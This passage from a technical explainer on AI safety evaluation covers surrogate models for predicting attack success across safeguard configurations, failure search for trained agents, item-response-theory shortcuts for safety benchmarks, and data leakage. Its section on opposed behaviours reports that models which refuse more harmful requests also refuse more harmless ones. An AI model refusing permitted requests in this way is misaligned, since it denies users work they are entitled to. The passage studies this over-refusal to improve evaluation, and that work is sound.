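A *decision tree* splits the configurations with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the output filter is on, and predicts the average result in each final group. It assumes that a few groups capture most of the variation. It can capture interactions because the second question can depend on the answer to the first. Single trees are unstable, so evaluators combine many trees. A *random forest* averages trees fitted to resampled data, and *boosting* fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

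A tree fitted to the three filter results predicts 20% for the untested pair, because 20% is the average in the group it falls into. This prediction is correct if the filters stop the same attacks and 20 points too high if they stop different ones. The spread between a forest's trees is the usual measure of its uncertainty, but it would be misleading here because every tree fitted to all three results predicts 20%, which makes the spread zero even though the pair is untested. Boosting has no such built-in measure, so the evaluator has to add one, for example by fitting further models to the upper and lower ends of the range of results.

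A small neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each. It assumes that a limited number of learned combinations of inputs explain the results. Because this assumption is weak, the network needs more data to fit. A network with ten inputs and just one hidden layer of 32 units has 385 coefficients. A single network also gives no margin of error for its predicted rate. A common solution is to train several networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions to estimate the error, but the spread will understate the error where the networks all make the same mistake.

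For 120 results on ten components, a regularised pairwise model on the log-odds scale is a sensible first choice, with the additive model as a baseline and a Gaussian process as an alternative. Trees and networks make more sense with thousands of results, as in the applications below.

### Searching for the failures of trained agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) faces thousands of randomly generated situations during training and fails in some of them. Training already produces records of these situations and their outcomes, so the tester needs no extra runs to collect them. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used these records to build INDAGO, a tool that searches for situations where the trained agent fails. They tested it on agents that park a car, make a humanoid walk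 and drive around a track.

The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts failure from a description of the situation. For parking, the description has 24 numbers, 20 of which record whether each parking space is occupied. Each agent had about 7,000 to 11,000 training episodes. An agent acts at random at first and fails almost everywhere, so many early failures are poor evidence about the finished agent. Removing the first 30% of episodes left only 194 to 270 failures per agent. Biagiola and Tonella gave failures extra weight in the fit, in proportion to their rarity.

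The resulting classifiers were poor by ordinary standards and too inaccurate to estimate how often an agent fails. On held-out training episodes, the driving classifier found 12% of the failures, and only 25% of the failures it predicted were real. The parking classifier found 17%, and 24% of its predicted failures were real. The walking classifier was the best. It found 48%, and 62% of its predicted failures were real.

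The surrogate was still useful for search. INDAGO starts from a situation that caused a failure in training, changes the details that most influence the prediction, and keeps changes that raise the predicted chance of failure. It runs the real agent only after this search. In 100 runs, random testing found about one failure. An older method, which generates many random situations and runs the one with the highest predicted risk, averaged about six across the three agents. The INDAGO version that Biagiola and Tonella recommend averaged nine, which is the basis for their claim of 50% more failures. For parking, though, INDAGO and the older method tied at 13, and replaying the training failures found 31.

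In a second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella used agents trained in easier conditions. Two of these agents had fewer than 20 failures for the surrogate to learn from. They replaced the pass/fail label with a measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the track. The number of failures found rose from 3 to 12 for the walking agent and from 3 to 10 for the driving agent, and stayed at 3 for parking. Ilyas and colleagues had similarly predicted a classifier's margin for the correct answer instead of whether it was right. In an attack evaluation, the surrogate could predict a graded harm score or the number of steps an attacker completed.

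A search that only maximises predicted failure tends to find the same failure repeatedly. INDAGO-Nexus, the 2025 successor presented in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, keeps the original surrogates but also rewards situations that differ from those already chosen. Over 50 runs per agent, the median number of distinct failures rose from 5 to 7 for parking and from 3 to 5.5 for driving, and stayed at 1 for walking, although the total number of parking failures fell from 14.5 to 10. The time to the first failure fell by 18% for parking, 36% for walking and 67% for driving. The driving figure is less certain because some tests ran on a considerably faster machine.

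### A bound on the surrogate's error in driving tests

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, wanted a guarantee as well as a prediction. They tested a self-driving system in five simulated traffic scenarios, each with two variants. The inputs were conditions such as the speed of another car, the distance to it and the weather. The output was the smallest gap between the self-driving car and other road users during a run, and the run counted as safe if this was at least 0.1 metres.

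They fitted a small neural network to 900 simulated runs, then refined it in ten rounds. Each round added 40 random runs and 10 runs at points where the network's predictions were extreme. Next they took the largest difference between prediction and simulation over a set of K random runs, and called it λ*. If

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − η, the surrogate is off by more than λ* in at most a share ε of cases. For this to hold, the K runs must be separate from the runs used to fit the surrogate. Finally, a verification program checked whether the network's prediction minus λ* stays above 0.1 metres for every possible input.

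Only three of the ten cases passed. In one emergency-braking case that failed, the surrogate predicted a comfortable gap of 5.5 metres at the point of failure, but λ* was 6.9 metres, so the surrogate was too inaccurate there to support a verdict either way.

One of the three passes also depended on discarding a run. In a scenario where the car follows a pedestrian, λ* was at first 13.4 metres because the car had stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason in one of 3,000 runs. Li and colleagues treated this as a glitch and refitted the surrogate without that run, which lowered λ* to 0.7 metres. The "safe" verdict therefore applies to the system without that glitch. An evaluator who removes an odd result from a safety test should report it separately, since it may be the failure the test was meant to find.

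The bound also requires many queries for a small system. With the study's values of 1% for ε and 0.1% for η, K is 1,582, which is more queries than the invented system has configurations.

### Predicting the effect of a change to a security rating

Hanad and colleagues had much more data for their email-security surrogate than most safety evaluators could collect. They removed duplicates from 375,408 records, which left 5,188 distinct configurations, and fitted 500 boosted trees. They put each organisation's configurations entirely in either the fitting set or the test set.

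The average error of 0.78 points applies to configurations that organisations really had, but the surrogate is meant to predict what would happen if an organisation changed its configuration. The average error in the predicted gain from adding SPF, a standard for verifying who may send email from a domain, was 15.0 points over eight organisations. For DMARC, a related standard, it was 8.2 points over 51 organisations, nearly as large as the average predicted gain of 9.7. A likely reason is that organisations choose their own settings. Those that use DMARC probably differ from the others in many ways, and when a model is fitted to existing configurations, its estimate of DMARC's effect can include the effects of those other differences. Sampling configurations at random avoids this, because the evaluator decides which components are on.

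Hanad and colleagues also tested how missing information affects the surrogate's predictions. They hid the less widely applicable checks and counted how many predictions moved by more than two points. The share was 2.3% with 22 of the 40 checks left, but 69% with 18 left. An evaluator who only tried removing one or two inputs could easily miss such a sudden change.

To catch unreliable predictions, they trained a second model to estimate which ones would be unstable in this way. In the DMARC cases, the average error was 9.4 points for the predictions it flagged and 6.9 for those it accepted. The flags helped somewhat, but the average error of the accepted predictions was still many times larger than 0.78.

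### Language models as surrogates

A language model can also act as a surrogate. The evaluator puts a few tested inputs and their results in the prompt and asks the model to predict the result for a new input. The small language model that Berrada and colleagues used to guide their choice of items, described in an earlier section, worked roughly this way. This approach requires no fitting, and the model can use background knowledge that is hard to put into a formula. The drawback is that its predictions also depend on how the prompt is worded.

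In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the prompt. The models saw a few points on a curve and predicted the rest. Their predictions improved when the prompt named the correct type of curve and got worse when it named a wrong one. A warning that many curves could fit the points made the predictions more spread out, mostly where the data were ambiguous, while an irrelevant warning about describing food had little effect. When the models predicted one point per prompt instead of the whole list at once, they stayed closer to the data and the warning about ambiguity had more effect.

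As Lei and Cooper added data points one by one, the models' confidence fell and then recovered. Adding the same points in a different order could also change the predictions, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives the same predictions in any order.

They also used the models to search for the best value of a function. On a well-known test function, a language model asked for one prediction at a time did better than a Gaussian process, although the prompt didn't name the function. The advantage disappeared when they moved the function's best points. The model's background knowledge seems to have helped only while the problem matched it. On a battery-design task, where the prompt described the physical problem, the language model did best.

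These were mostly small problems without noise, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the effects may not carry over to safety evaluations. Still, a prompt that describes a safeguard as "state of the art" could lower the predicted attack success rate without adding any evidence. An evaluator can check for this by replacing component names with neutral labels and seeing whether the predictions change.

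## Predicting a full safety benchmark from a few test items

The surrogates in the last section predict results for untested configurations. In this section the configuration is fixed, and the evaluator wants to predict its score on a whole benchmark after running only a few items. The training data come from source models that have already run every item. The usual methods are item response theory and ridge regression on a random set of items.

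### A random set of items and ridge regression

In an invented example, a safety benchmark has 1,000 items, and 40 source models have run them all. The evaluator runs the target model on 50 items drawn at random. If the target would score 80% on the full benchmark, its pass rate on the 50 items has a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points.

Ridge regression can reduce that error because it uses which items the target passed as well as how many. Each source model m supplies one row of data, consisting of its 50 results xₘⱼ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and its score yₘ on all 1,000 items. The fit chooses a constant w₀ and a weight wⱼ for each item to minimise

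Σₘ (yₘ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼxₘⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The target's predicted score is w₀ plus the weights of the items it passed. The penalty is essential because there are 51 coefficients and only 40 rows. The evaluator chooses λ by cross-validation, repeatedly leaving out some source models and checking how well a fit to the rest predicts their scores.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, credit this recipe to Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison of eleven prediction methods, which a later section covers. Using results from public leaderboards, Bowyer and colleagues improved the recipe in two ways. They added products of pairs of item scores, like the interaction terms in the last section, and they replaced the random draw with a search for items that are informative about the full score but overlap little with those already chosen.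 With 30 or 50 source models, the combination gave lower errors and better rankings than the other methods. With 15, there was too little data to identify the informative items, and a broad spread of items gave lower errors. The products improved predictions of pass/fail results but worsened predictions of graded scores.

This kind of regression tends to pull predictions towards the source models' average. Bowyer and colleagues found that their predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using their item sets on models far outside the source models' range. On a safety benchmark, an unusually unsafe model would get too good a score, which could lead to a false-safe error.

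### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Ridge regression gives each item a weight but doesn't describe how hard it is. Item response theory does, with a formula called the two-parameter logistic model:

Pⱼ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here Pⱼ(θ) is the probability that a model with *ability* θ passes item j. A model passes by giving the response that the benchmark rewards, so on a benchmark of harmful requests "ability" means a tendency to refuse. The item's *difficulty*, bⱼ, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. Its *discrimination*, aⱼ, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If b is 0 and a is 2, the chance rises from 12% at θ = −1 to 88% at θ = 1. If a is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so a pass is much weaker evidence about the model.

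The evaluator estimates a and b for every item from the source models' full results. Abilities have no natural unit, so the fit usually assumes that they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator then has to run the target model on only enough items to estimate its ability, θ.

*Fisher information* measures how much a result on an item helps with that estimate:

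Iⱼ(θ) = aⱼ² Pⱼ(θ)(1 − Pⱼ(θ))

A test item provides the most information when the model has an even chance of passing it. At that point, an item with discrimination a = 2 provides 1 unit of information and an item with a = 0.5 provides 0.0625, so the first provides as much as 16 of the second. An item that the model is almost certain to pass provides very little information, however high its discrimination.

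### An adaptive test, item by item

An adaptive test runs the item that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate and repeats. The invented benchmark below has five items. The last three columns give each item's information at the test's successive estimates of θ.

| Item | a | b | At θ = 0 | At θ = 0.52 | At θ = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | already run | already run |
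| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.80 | already run |
| C | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Before any results, the best guess is the average ability, θ = 0, with a standard error of 1. After each result, Spagliardi and colleagues update the estimate by repeating this step until θ stops moving:

θ ← θ + [−θ + Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ)] / [1 + Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)]

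The sums cover the items run so far, and xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The −θ in the numerator pulls the estimate towards the average, which keeps a single pass from making it infinite. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the bracket in the denominator.

Item A has the most information at θ = 0, so the test starts there. Suppose the target passes. The first step raises θ by (2 × 0.5)/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and further steps bring it to 0.52, with a standard error of 0.75. Item B is now the most informative, because its difficulty is a little above the new estimate. The target fails it, which lowers θ to 0.31 and the standard error to 0.63. The target then passes item D, which raises θ to 0.58 and lowers the standard error to 0.57.

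Three items leave a lot of uncertainty. Ten items that each provided 1 unit of information would reduce the standard error to 1/√11, or 0.30.

### From an ability to a score

A developer usually wants a score, which the fitted formula can be used to predict by estimating the target's chance of passing each item it hasn't run. At θ = 0.58, the chance of passing is 96% for item C and 57% for item E. Together with the two passes and one fail observed, this gives a predicted score of (1 + 0 + 1 + 0.96 + 0.57)/5, or 71%.

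Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied this way of estimating scores to language models in *tinyBenchmarks*. They grouped items with similar fitted parameters and ran one item from each group. They then combined a score that used predictions for the unrun items with a weighted average of the observed results. With 100 items, they estimated accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of about 14,000 questions, to within about 2 points on average. This held even for models newer than those used in the fit, though the newest model tested dated from January 2024. They expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but pass hard ones, and after rapid gains in capability. They recommended updating the items and the fit periodically.

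### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to safety on a larger scale. They tested 192 models, with about one billion to about a trillion parameters, once on each item in eight benchmarks. They then removed items without usable answers and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255.

To test shortened versions, they randomly split the models 20 times, with 75% in a calibration set and 25% in a test set. They used only the calibration models to fit the item parameters, choose the items and fit a regression that predicted the full score from the result of a short test. For comparison, they applied the same regression to 100 random sets of items at each length, so any difference comes from the choice of items. The 192 models include 36 from Qwen and 19 from Mistral, so many test models were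 closely related to models in the calibration set, and the splits don't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar kind of model.

They first looked at how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure. *Factor analysis*, a method that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few underlying quantities, pointed to three. These accounted for 77% of the variation in the models' abilities, compared with 47% for a single quantity. The third is less certain, because some of the statistical criteria favoured two. For each ability they built a fixed test of 25 items:

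| Ability | Benchmarks | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 and 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 and 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 and 0.87 |

The 75 items make up less than 2% of the suite. Choosing them carefully reduced the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but hardly at all for contextual harm. The grouping also shows that a benchmark's stated purpose can be a poor guide to what it measures. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests a model should refuse, yet its results were grouped with truthfulness rather than with the other refusal benchmarks.

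The error figures are probably on a score from 0 to 1, which makes them about 4 to 7 percentage points. In their blog post on the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation, but errors that small would preserve the ranking of the models almost perfectly, and the correlations in the table are too low for that. Predictions with errors of 4 to 7 points are accurate enough to detect a large change during training, but a developer with a 12% safety limit couldn't rely on them for a model near the limit.

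Adaptive tests did well when they were very short. About ten adaptive items estimated the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and ranked the models with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. The paper reports a saving of 97% to 99% relative to running the full benchmark, but ten random items would save just as much. If the error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, choosing the ten items adaptively reduces error as much as adding about 5 to 13 random items.

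At 25 items, the advantage of adaptive selection on these benchmarks shrank to between 4% and 21%. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat it on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer on a combined score for all eight, where it took about 55 random items to match 25 adaptive ones. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were about equal. Spagliardi and colleagues found a similar convergence on one of their benchmarks. They suggest that adaptive selection uses up the few highly discriminating items early, while a larger random sample includes many of them by chance.

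### Why small groups of models exaggerate the best items

Fisher information grows with the square of an item's discrimination, so any selection rule based on it favours items with the largest fitted discrimination. When there are few source models, many of those large values arise by chance. Suppose each of eight source models passes or fails an item by coin toss. The chance that every model that passes is safer than every model that fails, with at least one of each, is 7 in 256. In a benchmark of 500 such items, about 14 would separate the models perfectly. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit would push their estimated discrimination towards infinity, although the items measure nothing.

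Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the discrimination of the same items in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. In the same comparison on HarmBench, items kept 38%. Because information is proportional to the square of discrimination, the 28% figure means that the first fit overstated the AdvBench items' information about 13-fold. The standard errors of an adaptive test built on that fit would be far too small.

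They then regularised the fit with *priors*, assumptions about plausible parameter values that shrink extreme estimates. This raised the share of discrimination kept to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Even at 68%, the fit overstates the information by a factor of about two, so an evaluator should check the reported standard errors against the actual errors on held-out models.

They also tried adding a minimum chance of passing, like that of a test-taker who guesses, but this improved the fit only on HarmBench. They suggest that the judge there may be lenient on some items, so even an unsafe model would sometimes pass them. Giving every item the same discrimination worsened the fit on all eight benchmarks, according to a likelihood-ratio test.

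### Opposed behaviours in one average

Models do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Among the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, and both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

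Averaging a model's scores on harmful and harmless requests can hide large differences between models. In a hypothetical case, one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, while another refuses 70% and answers 65%. Both average 67.5%, but the second complies with six times as many harmful requests.

An average that combines benchmarks that reward refusal with benchmarks that penalize it is harder to predict from a few items, because the opposing signals partly cancel. For the plain average of the three benchmarks, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal, raised the correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation with 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than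 any of the tested item-selection methods provided.

The reversed average is easier to predict, but it isn't a better measure of safety. It measures strictness, because refusing harmless requests raises the score. A developer who cares about both harm and usefulness needs two scores, each with its own short test. Averaging also gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure, so adding another benchmark like HarmBench would increase the weight on strictness without adding much information.

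### Where adaptive testing gains little

Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models at a time and measured how well a short test reproduced their ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives the length at which adaptive testing first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and the better of two random-sampling methods at that length:

| Benchmark | Total items | Items run | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
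| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The gain was large on the first three benchmarks, small on WMDP and absent on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after 3,000 items, while random sampling had reached 0.90 with about 556. One possible reason is that only 29 models had been tested on SafetyBench, which left 19 for calibrating more than 11,000 items. However, WMDP had equally few models and still showed a small gain.

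The HarmBench result seems to conflict with the gain Fonseca Rivera's team found on the same benchmark. They measured the error of the predicted score as well as the ranking, and calibrated on considerably more models. Together, the two studies suggest that any benefit on HarmBench is modest and limited to very short tests.

Spagliardi and colleagues looked for a way to predict where adaptive testing would help. They expected it to help most where discrimination varies widely between items, because it can then pick out the few very informative ones. AIR-Bench 2024 fits this pattern, but SimpleSafetyTests and SafetyBench do not. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafetyTests, where the gain was large, and varied a lot on SafetyBench. A more reliable check is to hold out some source models and compare adaptive with random selection on them.

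They also tested fixed sets of items. They built the best sets by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the calibration models' total standard error. At the lengths in the table, these sets reached correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 on the five benchmarks other than SafetyBench, almost as good as adaptive testing. With a fixed set, every model answers the same items, which makes comparisons simpler, and the evaluator can run all the items in parallel.

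Item response theory can also spread out models whose scores bunch near 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. On 1,000 items, a model that scores 95.7% fails 43 and one that scores 99.9% fails one, so the raw results already separate the two clearly.

### How reliably a very small test ranks two models

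A short test can have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark and still misplace many models. If it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through a list of ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. An evaluator who wants to know which of two similar models is safer needs a more direct measure.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used up to 470 models and four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with 300 source models to guide the choice of items. With ten random MMLU questions, the models had to be 20 points apart, compared with 12.5 points when the tinyBenchmarks method chose the ten. The best method needed a gap of about 3 points on MMLU and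 6.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

That method, Anchor Points, groups questions on which the source models' confidence rises and falls together, then runs the central question from each group. It needs the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. Developers of closed models often don't release these probabilities, and free-text answers have no simple equivalent. Spagliardi and colleagues had to use pass/fail results instead in their safety tests. Their version did better than adaptive testing on HarmBench (0.94 with 17 items) but worse on Anthropic Red Team (0.77 with 51 items).

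With about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with every other method on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could separate models 2 points apart. But 250 questions may not be enough to compare similar models. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A 25-question test could reliably order only models at least 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods couldn't reliably order the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other. Safety evaluations would have the same problem when comparing a model before and after a small update.

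### When calibration is worth its cost

Item response theory and ridge regression both need full results from a set of source models. For a popular benchmark, these may already be public. Spagliardi and colleagues took four of their six datasets from an existing leaderboard and spent about $100 running 29 models on the other two. All fitting and item selection took one to two hours on ordinary processors. For a new agent benchmark that costs thousands of dollars per model, the source data would be the main expense. If the evaluator has to run 30 source models in full and each later test saves 97% of the cost of a full run, the method only starts saving money overall with the 31st target model.

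They recommend using item response theory for costly benchmarks that evaluators will reuse on many models, and running the whole benchmark when it is short or will be used only once. If the benchmark is long and there are no source models, the remaining option is a plain random sample of items, which at least doesn't depend on the target model resembling any earlier one.

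## Splitting the results into training, validation and test sets

A surrogate's error on held-out results is a good estimate of its error in use only if the held-out cases differ from the training data in the same way as the cases it will predict. An evaluator who wants to predict new combinations of ten familiar safeguards should therefore hold out some combinations. To predict the effect of a safeguard that the system doesn't have yet, the evaluator should choose one existing safeguard, hold out every result that includes it, and expect a larger error.

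### What to hold out

| Held-out unit | What a good test result supports |
|---|---|
| Items | Predictions of a system's results on more items from the same pool |
| Configurations | Predictions for untested combinations of components that the training data cover |
| A whole component | Predictions for a component that is never on in the training data |
| An attack type | Predictions for a kind of attack missing from the training data |
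| A model family | Predictions for a model with no close relatives among the source models |
| A later period | Predictions for models and attacks that appear after the fit |

Holding out an attack type means removing every result for that attack, from every configuration, from the training data. If a few stay in, the test becomes easier than the real task, unless the evaluator will also have a few such results in practice. For example, if a developer plans to run ten queries with any new safeguard before relying on the surrogate, the training data can include ten queries run with the held-out safeguard on.

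Some claims require holding out two kinds of unit at once. If every configuration in the invented example runs the same 500 prompts, holding out configurations tests predictions only for those prompts. For a claim about fresh attacks of the same kind, the evaluator could fit the surrogate to 96 configurations on 400 of the prompts, then test it on the other 24 configurations with the remaining 100. The test results would be noisier, and an unusually easy batch of 100 prompts would raise the results for all 24 configurations together.

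Splitting by unit gives only as many separate tests as there are units. The system has ten components, so the 120 queries can provide ten tests of a "new" component. The queries all come from one system, so no split of them can support a claim about a different AI model.

### The same records under harder splits

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of split matters. It used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collaborative suite of language tasks. Each record contains a model's family and size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score. The models date from 2020 to 2022, so the study is now mainly of interest for its design.

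Several surrogates predicted each record's score from its other entries. Their accuracy was measured by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. With a random split, a small neural network reached an R² of 0.95. However, many test records had near-duplicates in the training set. For example, if the test set contained a model's score on a task with two worked examples, the training set often contained the same model's score on that task with one or three.

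When Ye and colleagues kept all of a model's results on a task in the same set, the network's R² fell to 0.93. It fell further, to 0.86, when they held out all of a model family's results on a task. The training data still included that family's results on other tasks and other families' results on that task, as it would for a developer who has run a new family on some tasks and wants to predict its results on the rest.

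The split also affected which surrogate looked best. Boosted trees tied with the neural network on the random split, but fell behind it to 0.91 when the split kept each model's results on a task together. A random forest fell from 0.94 to 0.90. The simplest surrogate, which adds one effect for the model and one for the task, stayed at 0.71 because it is too crude to benefit from near-duplicate results. An evaluator who compares surrogates on a split that is too easy may therefore choose the wrong one and underestimate its error.

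### Setting aside 24 of the 120 configurations

In the invented example, the evaluator wants to predict the other 904 configurations of the same ten components, so configurations are the right unit to hold out. Suppose the 120 queries are a random sample. Before fitting anything, the evaluator draws 24 of them at random and stores their results where the fitting code can't read them.

The other 96 configurations serve as both training and validation data, through cross-validation. The evaluator divides them into eight groups of 12, fits the surrogate to seven groups, predicts the eighth, and repeats this until every configuration has a prediction from a surrogate fitted without it. The evaluator uses these predictions to choose the penalty and interaction terms, then fits the chosen version to all 96, predicts the 24 test configurations once, and reports the error. The final surrogate can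 be fitted to all 120 results, which will usually make it slightly more accurate than the one tested.

About 63% of the test configurations will differ from some training configuration by only one switch. Each configuration has ten neighbours that differ from it by one switch, and the chance that none of them is among the 96 training configurations is about (1 − 96/1,023)¹⁰, or 37%.

This is fair when the task is to fill in the rest of the same grid. The 904 unqueried configurations are as close to the training data as the test configurations are, so the test is as hard as the real task.

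The same test is misleading if the developer wants to add an eleventh safeguard, because none of the 120 queries had it on. A better test treats one of the existing safeguards as new. The evaluator fits the surrogate only to the queries with that safeguard off, about half of the 96, and predicts the results of the queries with it on. Repeating this for each safeguard gives ten prediction errors, one per safeguard.

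These errors will probably be large. A surrogate whose only inputs are on/off columns can't estimate the effect of a column that is always zero in the training data. A penalised fit sets that effect to zero, so the surrogate predicts that the new safeguard changes nothing. If the safeguard cuts the attack success rate by 8 points, the predictions will be about 8 points too high, even if the error on random configurations is only 1 or 2 points. Improving the predictions requires either a few real queries with the new safeguard on or inputs that describe safeguards, such as the kinds of attack each one blocks when tested alone.

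### How little 24 configurations can prove

Suppose the surrogate makes no false-safe errors on the 24 test configurations. If the true share of false-safe configurations is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁴. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 11.7%, so at 95% confidence the true share could be as high as 11.7%, or about 106 of the 904 unqueried configurations.

The table gives the same upper limit for other test sizes, and for tests that find one false-safe error.

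| Random test configurations | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A test set of 59 would leave 61 configurations for fitting, only five more than the pairwise model's 56 coefficients. Lowering the limit to 1% would take more than twice the whole budget.

A developer ships only configurations that the surrogate predicts to be safe, so the error rate among those matters more. If the surrogate predicts that ten of the 24 configurations meet the safety limit, and all ten do, the upper limit on that error rate is 26%. The developer therefore needs to run real evaluations on the configurations it intends to ship. The next section covers these evaluations.

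A test set of 24 is more useful for estimating the average absolute error. If the surrogate's errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 15% of its value. An estimate of 2 points would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to tell a useful surrogate from a poor one.

### Routes of leakage and how to check for them

Repeated runs are the simplest way for information to leak between sets. If the evaluator measures ten configurations twice and assigns a fifth of all the results to the test set at random, about three of the ten pairs will have one result on each side of the split. The surrogate can then do well on those test results by reproducing the training result for the same configuration. To check for this, the evaluator can give each configuration an identifier built from its full specification and confirm that no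 identifier appears in two sets. Configurations that differ only in a setting with no effect, such as the threshold of a filter that is off, should share an identifier. Duplicates can be very common, as in Hanad and colleagues' email-security records.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem when a surrogate predicts results on unrun items. An attack method may turn one harmful request into dozens of prompts that differ by a few words, and a random split will scatter them across the sets. The evaluator should put each request and all its rewordings in the same set. A text-similarity search can then find each test prompt's closest match in the training set, and the evaluator can read the most similar pairs. If the error is much lower for test prompts with a close match than for those without one, the average error understates the error to expect on new prompts.

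Related models, such as two sizes of one release or a model and its fine-tuned version, tend to fail on the same items. The evaluator should record each model's developer and base model, then compare the surrogate's error under a random split with its error when whole model families are held out. If the error is much larger with families held out, the surrogate depends on having models related to the target in its training data.

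Leakage can also occur before the fit, when the evaluator uses all the results to choose or compute the surrogate's inputs. Suppose 120 results are pure noise and the evaluator has 165 candidate inputs unrelated to them. The evaluator keeps the ten inputs that correlate best with all 120 results, then cross-validates a linear surrogate on those ten. The surrogate will appear to explain roughly a third of the variation. Leaving the test results out of the fit doesn't prevent this leakage, because they influenced the choice of inputs. Estimating an item's difficulty from data that include the target model's own results has the same flaw.

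To prevent this, every step that uses results should run inside the cross-validation loop, on the training part alone. The evaluator can test the whole procedure by shuffling the results among the configurations and running it again. If the procedure then does better on average than predicting the mean, information is leaking.

The last route is reuse of the test set. Suppose 20 versions of a surrogate each have a true average error of 2 points, and the evaluator measures them all on the same 24 configurations. If the measured errors were independent, the lowest would be about 1.4 points. In practice the versions make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but reporting the lowest figure would still overstate the surrogate's accuracy. Logging every time anyone opens the test results makes reuse visible, and a colleague can prevent it by holding the results and scoring only one submission.

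Ye and colleagues showed that the choice of settings alone can leak a lot of information. They held out every result for the largest version of PaLM, a Google model with about 535 billion parameters. When they chose the surrogate's settings using a tenth of the training data, R² on the held-out results was 0.15. When they chose them using a tenth of the held-out results instead, R² on the other nine-tenths was 0.57, even though the surrogate was still fitted without any held-out results. Adding that tenth to the training data raised R² only somewhat further, to 0.68.

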